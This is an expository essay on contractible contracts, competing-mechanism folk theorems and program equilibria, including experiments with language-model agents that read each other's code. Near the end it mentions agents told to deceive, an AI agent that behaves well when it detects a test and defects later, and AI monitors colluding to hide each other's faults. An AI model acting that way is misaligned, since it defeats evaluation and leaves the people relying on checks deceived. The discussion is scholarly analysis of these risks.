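Contractible contracts also require every principal's contract to be public. Attar, Campioni and colleagues (2021), in *Competing Mechanisms and Folk Theorems*, consider this too demanding for the markets they have in mind, such as auctions where sellers compete for bidders, or labour markets where workers apply for advertised jobs.

They give the objection only one sentence, but it is serious because the cartel has no protection against a discount that never appears in a public contract. In the two-firm example, suppose Firm 1 submits the cartel contract as expected and then secretly offers the customer a price of 8. Firm 2's price stays at 9 because its contract responds only to Firm 1's public text. Both types buy from Firm 1, which earns 8 instead of an expected 4.5.

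Szentes considers the objection that his model is unrealistic because real contracts never mention Gödel codes. He replies that the codes aren't essential, because any language that can express arithmetic, such as English or Hungarian, already contains texts that refer to each other. Each party can also use its own coding as long as the others understand the language. This is a good answer to doubts about whether firms could write such contracts, but it doesn't address whether they could read each other's.

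Even shelf prices can be hard to learn. Hess and Gerstner report that a manager of one of the five North Carolina supermarkets said they sent employees disguised as customers to Discount, with tape recorders in their pockets. Private terms with individual customers would be much harder to discover. The requirement is more realistic for tax laws and tariffs, which governments publish, and perhaps for programs whose source code others can read.

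### Relying on customers to report a deviation

If principals can't read each other's contracts, they may have to rely on agents' reports, as in Szentes's Example 5, the prisoner's dilemma with an agent who prefers mutual cooperation. For both principals to cooperate, the agent must have a choice of messages, even though she has no private information about herself. Suppose neither contract depended on her message. If one contract committed its principal to cooperate, the other principal would do better to defect. If both contracts left the choice open, both principals would defect.

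Yamashita's folk theorem relies instead on votes by three or more agents. Attar, Campioni and Piaser (2017), in *On Private Communication in Competing Mechanism Games*, describe the rule, under which a principal commits to follow a recommendation if all but one of the agents make it. With only two agents, a principal who hears conflicting recommendations can't tell which agent is lying. Han shows that in a somewhat different model, the agents need only report their own types and name the principal who has deviated, and a majority is enough.

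Relying on buyers' reports is an awkward way to run a price cartel, because buyers benefit when the punishment lowers the price. Suppose the three buyers in the constructed case each tell the sellers whether anyone has cheated. If all three falsely say yes, the price falls from 10 to 0. Telling the truth is an equilibrium only because no single buyer can change the majority report. Lying together is also an equilibrium, and no buyer is worse off in it. Contractible contracts avoid this problem because they don't need the reports.

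Exclusive dealing makes reports less reliable still, because an agent may talk only to the principal she deals with. Attar and colleagues give an example with two principals and three agents. One agent always deals with Principal 1, and the other two always deal with Principal 2. The principals' payoffs are:

| | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 1, 1 | −1, 2 | 0, 0 |
| a₂ | 1, −1 | −1, 0 | 0, 0 |
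| a₃ | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

In every equilibrium both principals get 0, however many messages the agents can send. Since 0 is also each principal's minmax value, a folk theorem would suggest that they can get 1 each by choosing a₁ and b₁. But Principal 2 would then gain by committing to b₂ instead. To deter this, Principal 1 would have to switch to a₂ or a₃, and the only agent who can tell it to do so prefers a₁ when Principal 2 chooses b₂. She therefore sends the message that leads to a₁, and Principal 2 gets 2. A contractible contract that prescribes a₃ after any deviation would deter Principal 2.

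Attar and colleagues point out that majority reports under exclusive dealing would need at least three agents for each principal. They also give an example where the folk theorem fails for another reason, which is that the agents choose whom to deal with. One principal suffers a large loss if both agents sign up with it or if neither does. It can secure 10 if contracts respond only to who signs up, but once one agent can send the other principal a single extra message, the first principal can end up with anything from 0 to 10. If it deviates, the agents may choose between the principals at random, which exposes it to the loss. This threat works even if the agents can talk to principals they don't deal with.

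A principal can also undermine punishment by telling some agents more than others. In an example from *Keeping the Agents in the Dark* (Attar, Campioni and colleagues, 2021), a deviating principal privately tells one agent what it will do. That agent then no longer wants to help punish it, and the principal gets more than its minmax value. They argue that this extends to contractible contracts, including those of Szentes, whereas the 2017 paper had suggested that such contracts limit the power of private messages because they can punish without the agents' help. The two claims are compatible if the punishment in the 2021 example depends on what the agents report. In Szentes's exclusive markets, the rivals of a seller who deviates offer terms that it can't profitably match, whatever the customer says, so private messages would not help the seller.

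## What do the results say about programs and AI agents that read each other?

A program that rivals can read and its owner can't change works much like a contractible contract, though Szentes's article doesn't discuss AI. An AI agent that submits such a program corresponds to one of Szentes's principals, because it commits itself and then acts. If two AI agents set prices for competing shops, they are the principals, and the customers are the agents. The vocabulary is confusing because AI researchers often use "principal" for the person an AI agent works for, as in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025).

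Research on AI agents that read each other's code draws mainly on a parallel literature in computer science. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) cites Peters and Szentes's paper as a parallel. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite neither that paper nor Szentes's article, and *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) doesn't cite them either.

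### Four related theorems

A program equilibrium is an equilibrium among players who submit programs that read each other's source code. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term in 2004, but in 1984 the economist Preston McAfee had already described a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. According to *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021), the study of conditional commitments in the prisoner's dilemma goes back to Howard's work on "metagames" in 1971.

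Tennenholtz's theorem and three later ones differ in what players submit and who has private information:

| | What players submit | Who has private information | What the paper proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennenholtz (2004) | Programs | Nobody | Any outcome that gives each player at least the minmax value can be an equilibrium |
| Kalai and colleagues (2010) | Commitment devices, in two-player games | Nobody | A folk theorem that also covers coordinated randomisation |
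| Peters and Szentes (2012) | Definable contracts | The players | Exactly which outcomes can be equilibria |
| Szentes (2015) | Definable contracts | The agents, but not the principals | Exactly which allocations can be equilibria |

Tennenholtz's theorem leaves open whether some program equilibria give a player less than the minmax value. Kalai and colleagues rule this out by letting players still choose their actions freely.

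The results also show that players who randomise separately can still coordinate. Suppose two firms want exactly one of them to enter a market, with each equally likely to enter. Each firm tosses a coin to choose between two devices, labelled "heads" and "tails". The devices read each other's labels, and Firm 1 enters if the labels match, while Firm 2 enters if they differ. As long as one firm's coin is fair, the other firm can't change the odds by its choice of label.

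Private information makes commitment harder, because a contract that depends on what a player knows can reveal it to everyone who reads the contract. Players with different information may therefore submit the same contract to disclose less. Peters and Szentes show that players with private information can't always achieve what a central mediator could arrange for them. This problem doesn't arise in the 2015 article, where the principals start with no private information. An AI agent that bargains for a user often has private information, such as the most the user will pay, so Peters and Szentes's earlier model will often fit it better.

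### Why Szentes did not use programs

Half of Szentes's theorem would still hold if contracts were programs, because the contracts that support an outcome only have to compare texts and look up a response, which a program can do. The other half, which limits how severely principals can punish each other, is harder to extend to programs.

In matching pennies, where Player 1 wants the choices to match, suppose each player submits a program that runs the other's program and then picks the best response. Player 1's program starts running Player 2's, which starts running Player 1's, and so on without end. Neither program ever outputs a choice, so the game has no outcome. No general test can screen out such pairs in advance, because no program can determine for every other program whether it will finish.

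Simulation undermines the limit on punishment. The punishers could submit programs that simulate a deviator's program and tailor the punishment to it, which might push the deviator below its minmax value. But the deviator's program could simulate theirs too, and Szentes sees no clear way to define the game when the simulations never finish.

One solution is to admit only programs that always finish, but Peters and Szentes consider such restrictions arbitrary. The choice of restriction can also change the result. Suppose Player 1 may submit only "heads" or "tails", while Player 2 may also submit a program that reads Player 1's submission and plays the opposite. All these programs finish, but Player 1 always loses and gets −1, which is below its minmax value of 1.

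Peters and Szentes don't limit contracts to programs. A definable contract only has to state a condition that is either true or false, even if nobody can work out which. For example, a contract could require a player to cooperate if the rival's program, given the contract's text, eventually cooperates, and to defect otherwise. If the rival's program runs forever, the condition is false and the contract requires defection, even though no program can reliably detect that another program will run forever.

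However, a court might not be able to discover it either. The contracts in Szentes's proof avoid this problem because a program can carry them out, but a deviator could submit a contract that no court could apply.

No definable contract can recognise every text that amounts to "always cooperate", so Peters and Szentes's 2009 draft goes too far when it also says that a definable contract, unlike a program, can respond to what a rival's contract does rather than how it is worded. A rival could write "cooperate if S is true, otherwise defect", where S is any statement of arithmetic. That text amounts to "always cooperate" only if S is true, so a contract that recognised every such text would have to tell every true statement of arithmetic from every false one. The logician Alfred Tarski proved that no arithmetic formula can do this. A definable contract can, however, depend on whether there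 is a proof that the rival cooperates, because a proof is a finite text with a code of its own.

### Cooperation without an exact copy

Programs that require an exact match are fragile. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself will defect against a copy that contains an extra comment. Likewise, if Firm 1 in the two-firm example submits C1 with one extra space, its contract still recognises C2 and charges at least 9, but C2 no longer recognises C1 and charges 0. Every customer then buys from Firm 2 for nothing, and each firm loses an expected 4.5.

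FairBot, a program from Bárász, Christiano and colleagues' *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), avoids this by looking for a proof. It cooperates if the standard axioms of arithmetic prove that the opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. It might seem that two FairBots would wait for each other forever, but they cooperate. Let M be the statement that both programs cooperate with each other:

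1. Suppose the axioms prove M. Then each program can find a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate and M is true.
2. This reasoning uses only the definitions of the two programs, so the axioms themselves prove "if M has a proof, then M is true".
3. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, says that if the axioms prove this about a statement, they also prove the statement itself.
4. The axioms therefore prove M, both programs find proofs and both cooperate.

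Two FairBots will cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages, because the argument doesn't require the programs to have the same text. FairBot cooperates only after proving that its opponent will, so an opponent can't exploit it as long as the axioms prove only true statements about the programs. But FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, even though FairBot would earn more by defecting.

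FairBot always has a definite result as a definable contract, since a proof either exists or doesn't, but as a program it may search forever when there is no proof. Critch therefore limits the length of the proofs and proves a version of Löb's theorem for this case, which shows that two such programs still cooperate if the limit is high enough. With the limit, the search always ends, but it can take impractically long. Duclaux and colleagues worked out what their proof-searching programs would do by proving theorems about them, without running the searches.

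GroundedFairBot, which Caspar Oesterheld proposed in 2019, uses simulation instead of proofs:

1. With a small probability ε, cooperate without looking at the opponent's program.
2. Otherwise, run the opponent's program against this one and do what it does.

When two copies meet, one may run the other, which may run the first again, and so on. Each program in the chain stops it with probability ε, so the chain averages 1/ε programs, or 20 if ε is 5%. The last program cooperates and all the earlier ones copy it, so both players cooperate.

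With the earlier payoffs for the prisoner's dilemma, a program that always defects against GroundedFairBot gets 3 with probability ε and 1 otherwise. Its average payoff of 1 + 2ε is less than the 2 from mutual cooperation if ε is below one half. GroundedFairBot needs random numbers and the ability to run the opponent's code, but no proofs. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), supporters of simulation consider it more robust than proof search.

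The method is harder to extend to three players. Each program would then have to run two others, each of which might run two more, and if ε is small, some branches may never stop. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, generalise GroundedFairBot and prove a folk theorem for programs that share a source of random numbers. The shared numbers let the programs stop all the branches at the same depth. They find that without shared random numbers, simulation can't support every outcome that Tennenholtz's theorem allows.

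Language models offer an alternative to proofs. Lin and colleagues point out that an AI agent can't make much sense of another's neural network, which consists of millions of numbers. They have the agents express their strategies as readable code, and use a language model to interpret the opponent's code and improve the response. This tolerates differences in wording, but doesn't give the guarantee that a proof does.

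### Tests with language models

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested how well language models understand such code. They took 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma from a public library and asked whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. They removed the comments and replaced the class names, because these might have given the answer away. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right for 88.0% of the strategies. When they scrambled all the other names too, it was right for 84.2%.

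Models have improved a lot since then, but the test is also easier than the task in a program equilibrium, where a player needs to know how the opponent's program will respond to the player's own program rather than to one simple opponent. Even a 12% error rate would be harmful if a single misreading triggered a punishment.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had AI agents write programs to play against each other. All the agents used the same language model, Kimi K2, but some were told to maximise their own payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting the opponent, and some to use deception where it helped. In each of ten stages, the two agents each wrote a program that could read the opponent's current code, and the programs played ten rounds of a game. Before writing its next program, each agent could see the opponent's last one and the results so far.

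One game was the prisoner's dilemma. The other was the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins. A player gains 1 point for taking a coin of its own colour and loses 2 points when the opponent takes a coin of that colour.

All three types generally did best against the cooperative type. The other two types exploited it, but only moderately, and the deceptive type didn't do much better than its opponents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the average payoffs to simulate a population in which more successful types spread. In the Coin Game, the pure payoff-maximisers took over completely. In the prisoner's dilemma, the population could settle on either the cooperative or the deceptive type.

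The paper describes the results as approximate program equilibria, but the evidence is thin. The simulation compared only three types of instruction, so it can't rule out that another program would have done better. The programs also read their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less afterwards, when the AI agents mostly reacted to what had happened earlier. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents settled on simple strategies that repay cooperation with cooperation, which work in repeated games even when nobody can read anyone's code. The agents could also rewrite their programs after every stage, so each commitment lasted only ten rounds, whereas Szentes's result needs commitments that still bind when a punishment is due.

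Other experiments let language models use agreements. Tewolde and colleagues' *CoopEval* (2026) tests models in four games where self-interest undermines cooperation, including the prisoner's dilemma. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) reports that all the models tested in *CoopEval* defected when nothing supported cooperation, and that contracts and mediation worked better than repetition or reputation.

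*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) examines AI agents that negotiate their own contracts, which range from formal to natural language. These agents sign a shared contract, whereas Szentes's principals each write their own. The two arrangements can have the same effect, because a set of separate conditional commitments can be equivalent to a joint unconditional one (*Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, 2020).

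### When programs know only part of each other

AI agents will rarely see each other's complete code. An agent might be able to test another without seeing how it works, or might know only which company made it. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program probabilities for which program the opponent has submitted, instead of the opponent's code.

They first prove that such information is useless if neither player randomises over programs and each can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the opponent but takes whatever action the player wants. The equilibrium outcomes are then the same as if the players had simply chosen actions, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection. The secret discount defeats Szentes's cartel in the same way, because the rival's contract can't respond to a discount it can't detect. Testing an AI agent beforehand doesn't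 solve the problem if it can tell a test from the real interaction, because it can behave well in the test and defect later.

Duclaux and colleagues tested how much information is enough, using eight programs for the prisoner's dilemma, including a FairBot with limited proofs. They varied how much each program learned about its opponent, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (its exact identity). They also varied the programs' caution, which is the probability each program required that its opponent was one it would cooperate with.

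Full cooperation became possible abruptly as the level of information rose. With a required probability of 80%, and information based on how the programs behave, every equilibrium was mutual defection at an information level of 0.47, but at 0.48 there was an equilibrium with full cooperation. With a required probability of 50%, a level of 0.14 was enough. If certainty was required, the information had to be complete. These thresholds depend on the eight programs and on an assumption about some proofs whose length nobody has determined. Under the opposite assumption, high levels of information still supported full cooperation, but there was no single threshold.

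Even with complete information, there were several equilibria. In some, both players always cooperated and got 2 each, and in others both always defected and got 0. In one other, they cooperated with each other 11 times out of 18 on average and got 1.5 each. When Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations in which more successful programs spread, every population reached full cooperation. With a larger set of ten programs, 97.5% of populations did. This suggests that programs may often end up cooperating, but the folk theorems don't guarantee it.

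Cooperation is also not always desirable. Szentes's model includes the customers, who may pay 9 instead of 2 when the firms cooperate. The prisoner's dilemma includes only the two players, so mutual cooperation looks like a pure gain. Duclaux and colleagues have a similar concern about AI agents that are supposed to check each other's work. If both agents would benefit from hiding each other's faults, their cooperation harms the people who rely on the checks.

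They conclude that designers should pay attention to how much AI agents can learn about each other. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner instead emphasise the benefits of readable code, which regulators and security teams can inspect. The two recommendations are compatible because an inspector can read both programs without letting them read each other.
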